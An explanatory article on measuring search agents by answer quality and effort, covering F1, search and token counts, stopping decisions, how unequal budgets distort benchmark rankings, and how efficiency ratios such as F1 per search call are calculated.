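# Measuring search agents by quality and cost: F1 per source, F1 per reasoning step, and the trade-off between exploration and efficiency

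## Search agents, F1 and what an answer costs

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by sending queries to a search tool, reading the results and deciding when it has read enough to answer. Search agents built for long tasks are called deep research systems, and several companies sell them. One agent may need three searches to answer a question that takes another agent fifty, so a useful comparison covers both the quality of the answers and the effort they took. Evaluators often measure quality with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when an answer is both correct and complete. There is no single measure of effort, so evaluators count searches, web pages, minutes, dollars or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes).

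Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents once and the model then writes its answer from them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, note that this older method cannot refine a query after a poor first result. A search agent can reword the query, follow up a name it has just read, or look somewhere else, but nobody knows beforehand how much an answer will cost.

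### The loop

Most search agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model reads the history so far, writes some reasoning, and either calls a tool or gives its final answer. If it calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the history, and the model repeats the process. The full record of one attempt, with its reasoning, actions, results and answer, is called a trajectory. A trajectory can also end without an answer if the agent reaches a limit, which Liu and colleagues set at 128 turns and 150 minutes. Their agents had one tool that searches and returns five results, each with an extract of up to 512 tokens, and another that fetches the full text of a document.

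In the conventional loop, every intermediate result goes back to the model. *OpenSaC* (2026) instead proposes grouping searches and routine operations, such as merging or filtering results, into small programs that run without calling the model after each step.

An invented example shows what can be counted. A user asks which museums in the province of Arvala opened before 1950 and charge no admission. Ten museums fit. The agent reasons that the tourist board probably keeps a list, and sends two queries together, one about free museums and one about old ones. It opens the tourist board's page and finds seven free museums, five with opening dates before 1950 and two with no date. It sends a third query to find the missing dates. The extracts mention 1938 and 1947, so the agent accepts both museums. But those are the years the collections began, and neither museum opened until the 1960s. A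 fourth query, about university museums, leads the agent to another page, where it finds one more museum that fits. It answers with a list of eight museums, six of which are correct. The four it missed are small village museums that appeared on neither of the pages it opened.

| What an evaluator might count | In this trajectory |
|---|---|
| Search calls (single queries) | 4 |
| Search turns (rounds of reasoning that end in one or more queries) | 3 |
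| Sources, if every different page in the results counts | 18 |
| Sources, if only the pages the agent opened count | 2 |
| Tokens the model read | 47,000 |
| Tokens the model wrote | 1,200 |
| Money | about 13 cents |
| Time | about 40 seconds |

The token figure is higher than the transcript's length of about 14,000 tokens because the model rereads the history at each of its six steps (three rounds of searching, two page visits and the answer). *SCOUT* (2026), a study of agents that read long texts, counts tokens in this cumulative way. The dollar cost is based on made-up prices of $2 per million tokens read, $10 per million written and half a cent per query.

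Agents differ more on some of these counts than on others, so the choice of count affects how they compare. Of the six agents that Liu and colleagues ran, gpt-oss-120b sent 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but took three times as many search turns, because GLM 5.1 typically sent nearly two queries per turn. The numbers of pages found and opened can differ even more widely. The median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33 across agents, with five results per search, while the median number of documents opened was between one and three. There is also disagreement about what should count as a source.

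Commercial tasks are larger than the museum errand. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, estimates that a typical task uses about 80 queries, reads 250,000 tokens, writes 60,000 and costs $1 to $3. Between 50 and 70 percent of the tokens read are "cached", meaning that the system has already processed the same text and can reuse the work. The heavier version, Deep Research Max, may use up to 160 queries and 900,000 tokens read, for $3 to $7. Google expects most tasks to finish within 20 minutes and stops any that reach 60.

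Lin and colleagues also measure redundancy, which is how often an agent repeats or nearly repeats a query. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) combines tokens read, tokens written and search calls into one total, weighting each by its typical price. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) uses the same total with the same weights.

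### Precision, recall and F1

The museum agent made two kinds of mistake. It listed two museums that do not belong, and it left out four that do. Precision measures the first kind: of the items in the answer, what fraction is right? Six of eight, or 0.75. Recall measures the second: of the items that should be in the answer, what fraction is there? Six of ten, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

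F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Doubling the number of right items and dividing by the combined length of the two lists gives the same result, 12 / (8 + 10), and is often easier.

F1 penalizes a gap between precision and recall more than an ordinary average does. An agent that names just one museum, correctly, out of ten has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The average of the two is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. An agent that lists a hundred museums, including all ten correct ones, has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is also 0.18. To score well, an agent has to search widely and check what it finds.

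In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rank agents by this kind of F1 on 900 questions, many of which ask for complete lists. They compute F1 for each question and average the results, using a second language model to judge whether an item in the agent's list means the same as one in the reference list. They also report a stricter figure, the share of questions on which the agent's list has no missing or extra items. The top agent in their comparison, the version of Google's Gemini Deep Research available at the time, had an average F1 of 81.9 percent and gave perfect lists for 66.1 percent of questions. On the strict measure, the museum agent gets zero, the same as an agent that found nothing.

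The gap grows with the size of the task. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can fill in whole tables from the web, and counts a table as a success only if every entry is right. The best system had a success rate of about 5 percent, even though F1 over single entries could approach 80 percent when agents had enough attempts. One task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours over fifteen years, in a table of 533 rows and five columns. An agent that got each cell right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, would produce a flawless table only about 7 times in 100.

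F1 therefore depends on what counts as one item. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) scores tables by row, by cell and as a whole. If an agent fills in a table of ten rows and five columns and makes one mistake in every row, its F1 is 0.8 by cell but zero by row. When the answer is a written report, evaluators can break it into claims and treat each claim as an item.

Papers on short factual questions often use F1 differently, to measure the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Precision is then the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) accepts any answer that scores at least 0.6. This rule takes little compute and needs no judge, but it can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If the reference is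 "University of Edinburgh", the wrong answer "University of Glasgow" shares two words of three and passes with a score of 0.67. The right answer "She studied at the University of Edinburgh in Scotland" scores about 0.5 and fails. An F1 of 0.67 over words therefore should not be compared with an F1 of 0.67 over museums, because they measure different things.

Accuracy is simpler than either. It is the share of questions that an agent gets right, with no partial credit, and it suits questions that have one short answer. Liu and colleagues used it on 830 such questions, with a language model marking each answer correct or incorrect. Gupta and colleagues point out that on a question with a single answer, F1 over items and accuracy are the same number, since the agent either has the one item or does not. (This takes the strict view that two candidate answers count as a failure.)

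Plain accuracy gives every unsuccessful attempt a zero, so it does not show how an agent failed. Rousseau and colleagues sort these attempts into confident wrong answers, admissions that the agent does not know, attempts that ran out of tool calls, and attempts that broke off without a proper answer. Some questions have no answer, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup, and for those Xie and colleagues count a refusal to answer as correct.

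### When to stop

After its fourth query, the museum agent could have searched again. If a fifth query had found one of the missing village museums, the list would have had seven right out of nine, and F1 would have risen from 0.67 to 0.74. If it had added a museum that only seemed to fit, F1 would have fallen to 0.63. If it had found nothing, F1 would have stayed the same. In all three cases, the agent would have used one more query and read the history again. That reading alone would have taken about 15,700 tokens, a third of everything the model had read up to then, because the history is longest at the end. The trade-off between exploration and efficiency is that another search may find missing evidence but always uses more tokens.

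*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies a rule from decision theory to sorting through documents. Under this rule, another observation is worth getting only if its expected value exceeds its cost. If the fifth query had one chance in three of finding a missing museum and one in six of adding a false one, the expected gain would be a little under 0.02 of F1, for about four cents. Whether that gain is worth the money depends on the user. A tourist would probably stop there, while someone compiling an official register of museums would go on for much longer.

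The agent cannot do this sum, because it does not know that there are ten museums, or that four are missing, and has only a rough idea of what the next query will bring. Gupta and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "It does not exist". A run of useless results is some evidence that nothing is left to find, but it may also mean that the queries were bad. According to Zhang and colleagues, an agent can fail by giving up at the first useless result and missing what a better query would have found, or by never giving up and using up its whole budget on searches that could not succeed.

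Xie and colleagues let o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, use between 0 and 19 search turns. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off, while the cost per correct response kept rising. But some questions need a long search. In the trajectories that Liu and colleagues collected, roughly 8 to 14 percent of each agent's correct answers came on questions where the first document sufficient for the answer turned up only after the twentieth search. A strict limit of 20 searches would have put those answers at risk, and an agent in the middle of a long search can't be sure whether more searching will help.

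Some evaluators combine quality and efficiency into one number by dividing answer quality by the effort used. *SCOUT*, for example, reports accuracy per thousand tokens. If F1 is divided by the number of searches, an agent that reaches the same F1 as another with half as many searches scores twice as high.

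## Why accuracy alone misleads when agents search unequally

Liu and colleagues point out that researchers still report progress on search agents mainly as accuracy, without reporting it relative to effort. Accuracy is hard to interpret when one agent has searched far more than another, because the score doesn't separate the effect of letting the same agent search more from differences between agents that search a lot and agents that search less. The evidence so far suggests that a larger search budget usually helps a given agent, up to a point, but that the agents that search most are not the most accurate.

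### One agent, several budgets

A common test is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. Each has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. One example asks for a fictional character (Plastic Man) who sometimes speaks directly to the audience, once received help from ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. A single search rarely finds an answer like that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's paper among the evidence that models can score higher when they are allowed more computing per task.

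In 2025, Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in BrowseComp performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the figure to 95 percent. But the analysis covered more than one model, so it didn't separate the effect of token use from the effect of the model. If better models also tend to use more tokens, token use will predict success even where the extra tokens did not cause it. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 raised performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, so the choice of model clearly mattered too.

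A cleaner test varies the budget while keeping the agent the same. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on 100 BrowseComp questions, with one tool call per turn, and forced it to answer when it reached a set number of turns.

| Turn limit | Average turns used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 44 |
| 25 | 20.3 | 55 |
| 50 | 31.9 | 60 |
| 100 | 45.7 | 66 |
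| 150 | 49.8 | 70 |
| 300 | 54.7 | 67 |

These figures form a gain curve, which shows how answer quality changes with the amount of search. The agent gained about four points of accuracy per turn over its first ten turns, one point per turn up to an average of 20, and half a point per turn from there to its peak of 70 percent. The final drop to 67 percent is a difference of three questions, too few to show that the extra searching did harm. The turn limit also overstates how much the agent searched. From the lowest setting to the highest, the limit rose thirtyfold but the average number of turns rose less than sixfold, because the agent usually answered before reaching the limit.

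Raising the token limit does not make every agent more accurate. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the company's own tests on BrowseComp, with limits of 1 million to 10 million tokens per question. Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, became more accurate as the limit rose, although Opus 4.6 did not use its full allowance on most questions. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve. When the two Opus models used the same number of tokens on average, Opus 4.6 was still 20 points more accurate, so unequal token use cannot explain that gap.

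How much a larger budget helps also depends on the task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports tests of models with large token budgets on coding, cybersecurity, mathematics and medicine. Extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work, and on a medical benchmark every model's performance leveled off within the usual budget. A large budget probably helps on BrowseComp, because an agent can test a candidate answer against the clues in the question. An agent compiling a list of museums can check each museum but not whether the list is complete, so it may gain less.

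### How a budget can pass for ability

The scores of 44 and 70 percent in the table above come from the same agent with different limits. If two companies had each published one of these scores, most readers would have concluded that one company had built a much better agent.

Unequal budgets can also reverse a ranking. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, tests each model with a maximum of 1, 5 or 25 turns. The table shows four results from its *BrowseComp* (2026), with the search engine in brackets.

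| Model and search engine | 1 turn (%) | 5 turns (%) | 25 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Perplexity) | 35.8 | 66.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Perplexity) | 46.3 | 65.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Parallel) | 20.0 | 35.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Parallel) | 23.7 | 42.5 | 56.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by about ten points with one turn but trails by almost seven with 25. The order reverses with each of the three search engines that OpenRouter tried on both models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also switch order between 5 and 25 turns. OpenRouter ran different numbers of questions per configuration (for example, 573 for Opus 5 at 25 turns and 632 for Sol), so the 1.3-point gap at five turns means little, but the gaps at one and 25 turns are much larger.

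The one-turn result may partly reflect whether agents gave an answer at all, rather than how well they searched. In a sample run of the Plastic Man question, an agent on a small budget used its only step for two broad searches and then stopped without answering, which OpenRouter scores as zero. The one-turn ranking still matters to someone limited to one round of searching, but it would be a mistake to compare Opus 5 at 25 turns with Sol at one and attribute the difference to ability.

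Mismatches like that are harder to spot when the extra budget comes from the software around the model. A long search may fill the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Some reported BrowseComp scores, including those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, come from agents that then erase the history and restart from the original question. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of an open model, treats these restarts as extra computing and scores its own agent on a single attempt of up to 200 tool calls. The difference could be large. If each attempt had an independent 40 percent chance of finding the answer, an agent allowed three attempts would find it 78 percent of the time.

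Teams of agents raise the same problem. Anthropic found that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 models working under it, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal research test. But Anthropic also reported that its teams typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many, and that teams succeed mainly because they help use enough tokens. Anthropic would have had to give the single agent as many tokens as the team to separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of using nearly four times as many tokens.

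McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models across a wide range of matched budgets. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, none of which tested web search, and found that newer models usually pulled ahead at large budgets. Testing at a single low budget can therefore hide progress. AISI explains that a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so an agent that fails one may only have run out of tokens.

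Agents with the same turn limit can still do different amounts of searching. Lin, Liew and colleagues also let their agent make several tool calls in each turn. Under the same ten-turn limit, accuracy was 44 percent with one call per turn and 56 percent with eight.

### Do heavier searchers do better?

Agents given the same limit can still search different amounts. To find out whether agents that search more do better, an evaluator has to keep everything else equal, including the search engine. In OpenRouter's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 82.2 percent at 25 turns with the Exa search engine and 89.0 percent with Perplexity.

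Liu and colleagues compared six agents with the same search engine, tools and limits. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each of its 830 questions, people have marked the documents that contain relevant evidence, about six on average. About three of those are "gold" documents, which contain enough to work out the answer. With these labels, Liu and colleagues could measure what an agent found separately from what it answered.

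| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Median search calls | Median context (thousand tokens) | Gold documents found (%) | Ended without an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 14 | 52 | 78.7 | 9.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 22 | 68 | 78.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 21 | 72 | 75.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 19 | 66 | 63.0 | 1.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 30 | 84 | 64.2 | 38.0 |
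| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 33 | 86 | 52.0 | 12.8 |

GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy with the fewest searches, and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest accuracy with the most. Accuracy correlated strongly (0.99) with the share of evidence documents that agents found in their first 25 searches, but only weakly (0.16) with context size, the amount of text in the agent's history at the end.

Correlations across six agents are fragile. The figure of 0.16 uses each agent's average context size, but the medians in the table give about −0.81. They differ because a few very long searches pull up the averages of agents such as Kimi K2.6 (93,000 tokens on average, against a median of 68,000). Neither figure suggests that reading more makes an agent more accurate, but the first is a weak positive correlation and the second a strong negative one. The correlation with evidence is more stable. It stayed at 0.96 or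 above when Liu and colleagues resampled the questions and left out one agent at a time, though these checks can't show where a seventh agent would fall.

A stronger test compares agents on the same question, so that easier questions can't make one agent look better. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others found none. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time. The others did so only 2.2 percent of the time, so the agents could rarely answer from memory. In a statistical model of all the trajectories, differences in the gold documents found accounted for 56 to 60 percent of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b. Again, more searching was not associated with success. When agents disagreed about the answer, those that were right had made 14 fewer search calls on average.

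Since all six agents used the same search engine, the differences in what they found must come from their queries. One fault was repeating queries, and gpt-oss-120b did this most, sending nearly the same query twice in a row in 5 percent of cases, while no other agent exceeded 1.5 percent. Frequent changes of direction did not distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Kimi K2.6 changed direction most often and was the second most accurate.

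Liu and colleagues then ran four of the agents on the live web, using 200 BrowseComp questions and a commercial search engine. Nobody has marked the relevant documents on the whole web, so a language model judged whether an agent had gathered enough facts to answer. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions where the facts were sufficient, and at 0.12 with the number of calls. GLM 5.1 again had the highest accuracy and made the fewest calls, scoring 64.0 percent with about 65 per question, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.5 percent with 81. This test covered only four agents, down from six, and a language model judged the evidence, but the findings make it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one document collection.

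### Why wrong answers take longer

Liu and colleagues split each trajectory in the main experiment into episodes, each consisting of one search call and any documents the agent opened before the next. Between 77.5 and 93.6 percent of episodes, depending on the agent, added no new evidence. Useful finds tended to come early. GLM 5.1 found a gold document within five searches on 51.9 percent of questions. After 25 searches, every agent was within 4 to 10 points of its highest share. Only 0.2 to 3 percent of each agent's correct answers were on questions where the first gold document came after the 40th search.

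The percentages make the searching look more wasteful than it was. If an agent made 30 searches and found six evidence documents, each in a different search, 24 of its searches, or 80 percent, would still have found no new evidence document. A search can also help by ruling something out. One question required the agents to identify a US state from clues about its capitol building, its population growth and its governor's marriage. Kimi K2.6 made 37 searches, working through candidates that included Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix before it reached Idaho and gave the right answer, the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 made 38 searches but settled early on Uttarakhand in India and named a Himalayan bird.

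Trajectories that ended in a wrong answer were, on average, 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. But their last new piece of evidence arrived only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later than in successful ones, so most of the additional searching produced nothing. The typical length of this unproductive tail ranged from one episode for GLM 5.1 to 19 for gpt-oss-120b. In 48 to 64 percent of failed trajectories, the agent never found a gold document. The agent keeps searching because it still has no answer, which Liu and colleagues call "rational continuation under failed retrieval".

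Long searches are therefore partly a result of difficult questions, and their poor results do not show that searching is useless. In an invented example, an agent faces 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. It makes 5 searches on each easy question and gets 45 right, and it makes 30 searches on each hard question and gets 15 right. Its wrong answers take 27 searches on average and its right answers 11, a ratio of 2.4, which is within the range that Liu and colleagues observed. Yet if the agent were limited to five searches per question, and the hard questions all needed more, its accuracy would fall from 60 to 45 percent.

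Comparing agents on the same question does not fully solve this problem. An agent whose second query happens to work can stop early with the right answer, while one whose queries fail keeps searching and is more likely to end up wrong. To learn how much the extra searches help, an evaluator has to vary the search budget and measure how the results change.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon et al., 2026) allowed ten models up to 10 search calls on each of 300 questions about Korea, all written and checked by native speakers. Eight of the models averaged at least one more call when they were wrong than when they were right. GPT-5.5, the most accurate at 45.7 percent, averaged 7.1 calls when right and 9.2 when wrong. A.X-4.0, a Korean model, did the opposite, averaging 2.4 calls when right and 1.4 when wrong. It was right only 5.3 percent of the time, and its low call counts suggest that it often stopped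 searching too early.

Lee and colleagues warn that these averages do not show whether 10 calls were enough, so they doubled the limit to 20 for two models on 100 questions. Accuracy went from 29 to 28 percent for Gemma-4-31B-it and from 12 to 16 percent for K-EXAONE-236B-A23B. With so few questions and one run per setting, either change could easily be chance. The old limit may also have mattered little for Gemma. On the 300 questions, it averaged 8.1 calls even when wrong, so it must often have stopped before reaching 10. K-EXAONE averaged 9.5 calls when wrong, so a higher limit could help it more.

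The result contrasts with the BrowseComp gain curves, where the agent that Lin, Liew and colleagues tested gained 11 points when its limit rose from 10 to 25 turns. The two experiments used different models, questions and search tools, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that an evaluator can't assume a larger budget would have raised a low score. Lee and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble keeping track of candidates and clues across searches. One model, asked for a song from a television drama, settled on the wrong drama before checking the other clues and then searched for evidence that fit it.

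### Different failures behind similar scores

An agent that never finds the evidence needs different help from one that finds it and still gets the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues call an error a retrieval gap if no gold document came up during the search, and a utilization gap if one did. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6 to 64.1 percent of the errors for five of the six agents, and 68 to 88 percent in the live-web test. In most of the retrieval gaps on BrowseComp-Plus, the agent had not found a single relevant document, which suggests that it was looking in the wrong place from the start.

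Kimi K2.6 was the exception, as utilization gaps caused 52 percent of its errors. Its accuracy was less than a point above that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose errors came mostly from missing evidence. The contrast is sharper among the questions Kimi K2.6 answered, where only 24.4 percent of its errors were retrieval gaps. Better queries might help DeepSeek V4 Pro a lot, but Kimi K2.6 would probably gain more from checking its answers against the evidence it had already found.

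A utilization gap doesn't always mean the agent reasoned badly. A document counted as found once it appeared in the search results, even if the agent saw only a short extract and never opened the page. In 43.2 percent of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, only some of the gold documents had appeared. Liu and colleagues also estimate that about a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers differed from the reference mainly in formatting or small details. They based this on how closely the letters in the two answers matched, which, like word overlap, can make a wrong answer look nearly right. Better searching may not fix some errors, since GPT-4o still got 12.5 percent of the questions wrong when it was given all the evidence documents.

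Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also had similar accuracy, at 52.2 and 55.2 percent. Qwen3.5 answered almost every question and was often wrong. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer to 38 percent of the questions, nearly always because its history no longer fit in the context window. When it did answer, it was right 84.1 percent of the time, though the questions it failed to finish were also harder for the other agents. It typically made 30 searches, compared with 19 for Qwen3.5, and extracts from search results took up 85 percent of its history. About one in nine of its searches never reached the search engine because the testing software did not accept their format. The two agents are only three points apart in accuracy, but Tongyi DeepResearch mainly needs a way to keep its history short, while Qwen3.5 needs to give up a wrong first guess sooner.

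## How F1 per source and similar ratios are calculated

Scores that divide quality by effort are called efficiency ratios:

efficiency = quality / effort

The museum agent had an F1 of 0.67 and sent four queries, so its F1 per search call was 0.17. Its F1 per source was 0.33 counting only the two pages it opened, or 0.04 counting all 18 pages in the results, so a ratio means little unless its unit is stated. Some evaluators invert the ratio and report effort per correct answer, so lower is better.

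When a test has hundreds of questions, the evaluator can calculate a ratio for each question and average the ratios, or divide the total F1 by the total number of sources or steps. The evaluator must also decide which questions to include and how to handle those where an agent did not search. These choices can change which agent ranks higher.

### The average of ratios

Wen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *SmartSearch*, calculate a ratio for each question first. They train a small model to write better queries, and they measure its "search efficiency" as follows:

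search efficiency = (1/N) × the sum, over all N questions, of (F1 / search calls)

F1 here measures word overlap with the reference answer. A perfect answer adds 0.5 to the sum if it took two calls and 0.2 if it took five. An answer that shares no words with the reference adds nothing, however many calls it took.

SmartSearch had the highest search efficiency of the methods Wen and colleagues compared, and they conclude that better queries led to fewer wasted searches. But SmartSearch also had the highest F1, averaging 47.2 percent over four sets of questions, against 39.5 percent for the next best method. If both methods had made two searches on every question, their search efficiencies would have been 0.236 and 0.198, and SmartSearch would have looked 19 percent more efficient only because its F1 was higher. To show that an agent wastes fewer searches, an evaluator has to report the number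 of searches as well as the ratio.

The formula comes from *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (2025). Chen, Dong and Dou apply it there to tools in general, including programs that run code. They use it to detect overuse of tools, and they add a second score, "necessity", to detect underuse. To calculate necessity, they count, for each question, the rival methods that made more calls and were wrong, and subtract those that made fewer calls and were right. They then average the results and rescale them. Necessity does not depend on whether the agent's own answer was right, and against a fixed set of rivals, an extra call can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. An agent that never used a tool would get the best score available, so necessity, as defined, does not detect underuse.

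### The ratio of totals

The alternative is to divide the total quality across all questions by the total effort. An example with two questions shows how much the results of the two methods can differ.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First question | F1 of 1 after one call | F1 of 1 after four calls |
| Second question | F1 of 0 after nine calls | F1 of 1 after four calls |
| Average of ratios | (1/1 + 0/9) / 2 = 0.5 | (1/4 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.25 |
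| Ratio of totals | 1/10 = 0.1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

A is twice as efficient as B by the average of ratios, but less than half as efficient by the ratio of totals. Most people would rather use B, because it answered both questions and made fewer calls in total.

The average of ratios gives every question the same weight. A's second question contributes zero, and would still contribute zero if A had made 900 calls on it. The ratio of totals is also an average of the per-question ratios, but it weights each question by the number of calls it took. For A, that gives (1 × 1 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.1, so all nine wasted calls lower the result.

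The average of ratios is the expected quality per call on a question picked at random, while the ratio of totals is the quality per call that a customer gets when paying for the whole batch. Most people who ask about efficiency want the ratio of totals, because they also pay for the calls made on failed questions.

A formula connects the two:

ratio of totals = average of ratios + covariance(effort, ratio) / average effort

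The covariance is negative when the questions that took the most effort had the lowest ratios. This is the usual pattern, because agents tend to search longer when they end up wrong, and it makes the average of ratios higher than the ratio of totals. The invented agent from the previous section got 45 of 50 easy questions right with 5 searches per question, and 15 of 50 hard ones right with 30 per question. Its average of ratios is 0.095 correct answers per search, while its ratio of totals is 0.034.

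Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, define "tool productivity" as the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls across all test questions. They assume that each model needs some minimum number of calls, possibly zero, to answer a given question correctly. Their training method, OTC (for "optimal tool calls"), scales down the reward for a correct answer as the number of calls grows.

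Wang and colleagues report that OTC cut tool calls by up to 68.3 percent and raised tool productivity by up to 215.4 percent, with comparable accuracy. The second figure follows from the first, because an agent that gives the same number of correct answers with 68.3 percent fewer calls multiplies its productivity by 1 / 0.317, an increase of about 215 percent.

A limit on tool calls can affect the ratio. *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a later training method, reports more than 3.6 times the tool productivity of OTC on competition mathematics. It also reports that OTC lost accuracy, by 14.2 percent in one case. However, OTC had a limit of three tool calls per problem and AdaTIR had a limit of one, so the limit alone could explain much of the gap in productivity. When AdaTIR and another method, ToRL, both had a one-call limit, AdaTIR's productivity was 124 percent higher because it made 44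 percent fewer calls and solved more problems.

### When the agent does not search

An agent that answers from memory makes no search calls, so calculating its ratio for that question requires dividing by zero. This is common on easier questions. Xie and colleagues found that six models made an average of 0.62 searches per correct response. Because searches are counted in whole numbers, at least 38 percent of those responses must have involved no search. The definitions in *SmartSearch* and in the earlier work by Chen and colleagues include no rule for this case.

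Several fixes are possible, and they give different results. Suppose an agent answers one question perfectly from memory and a second perfectly after two calls, but gets a third completely wrong after four.

| Repair | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out questions with no calls | (1/2 + 0/4) / 2 | 0.25 |
| Count no calls as one call | (1/1 + 1/2 + 0/4) / 3 | 0.50 |
| Add one to every count | (1/1 + 1/3 + 0/5) / 3 | 0.44 |
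| Use the ratio of totals | 2/6 | 0.33 |

Leaving out a question the agent answered correctly without searching discards its most efficient result. Counting it as one call treats remembering an answer and finding it with a single search as equally efficient. There is some reason to add one to every count, since giving the answer is also a step, but the number added is arbitrary and can change the ranking. With one added to each count, agent A from the earlier table scores 0.25 and agent B scores 0.20. With two added they tie, and with three B scores higher.

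The ratio of totals has a zero denominator only if the agent never searches, but it can still mislead. An agent that correctly answers nine questions from memory and a tenth after one search scores ten correct answers per call, which reflects what the model remembers more than how well it searches. Dividing by tokens or money avoids the zero denominator, because even an answer from memory uses some of both.

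*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks involving files, images and spreadsheets, and measured the share of each model's tool calls that produced new evidence or helped to produce it. The average for each model excludes failed runs as well as runs without calls. On the 43 harder tasks, the share was 54.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but Sonnet solved only 41.9 percent of those tasks and Opus solved 60.5 percent. Opus's average therefore covers more tasks, probably including difficult ones that Sonnet failed. For direct comparisons, the paper uses only the tasks that both models solved, which removes the mismatch but leaves out every task that only the better model solved.

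### Extreme values and confidence intervals

A few unusual questions can dominate an efficiency ratio. Quick successes have the most influence on an average of ratios, because a perfect answer after one call adds as much as twenty perfect answers that took twenty calls each. A ratio of totals is more sensitive to very long searches. If an agent makes 10 calls on each of 99 questions and 1,000 on the last, the last question roughly halves the ratio.

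A confidence interval shows how much the result depends on which questions happened to be in the test. The simplest way to get one is the bootstrap. The evaluator randomly draws as many questions as the test contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. After doing this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the middle 95 percent of the ratios as the interval. Each question's quality and effort have to be drawn together because they are related.

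For a ratio of totals, R, there is also an approximate formula for the standard error:

standard error ≈ (1 / average effort) × √[sum of (quality − R × effort)² / (N × (N − 1))]

For the invented agent with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, the standard error is about 0.005, so its ratio of 0.034 correct answers per search has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.025 to 0.044. That interval extends more than a quarter of the ratio in each direction, so with 100 questions, a 10 percent difference between two agents could easily be due to chance.

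A comparison of two agents is more precise when both face the same questions and the evaluator draws the same sample for both, because a hard question then affects both results. Liu, Tan and colleagues compare numbers of tool calls this way. On the 158 tasks that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra both solved, Astra averaged 15.2 calls and Terra 18.9. The interval for the difference is 2.8 to 4.8 calls, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Qwen4-Max averaged 0.3 fewer calls than its predecessor, but the interval runs from 2.4 fewer to 2.1 more, so the two may need the same number of calls. The same method works for a difference between two efficiency ratios.

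### Tokens per correct response

Xie and colleagues turn the ratio of totals over. Their metric, Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of correct responses, with cost measured in tokens:

TPC = total of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × search calls) / number of correct responses

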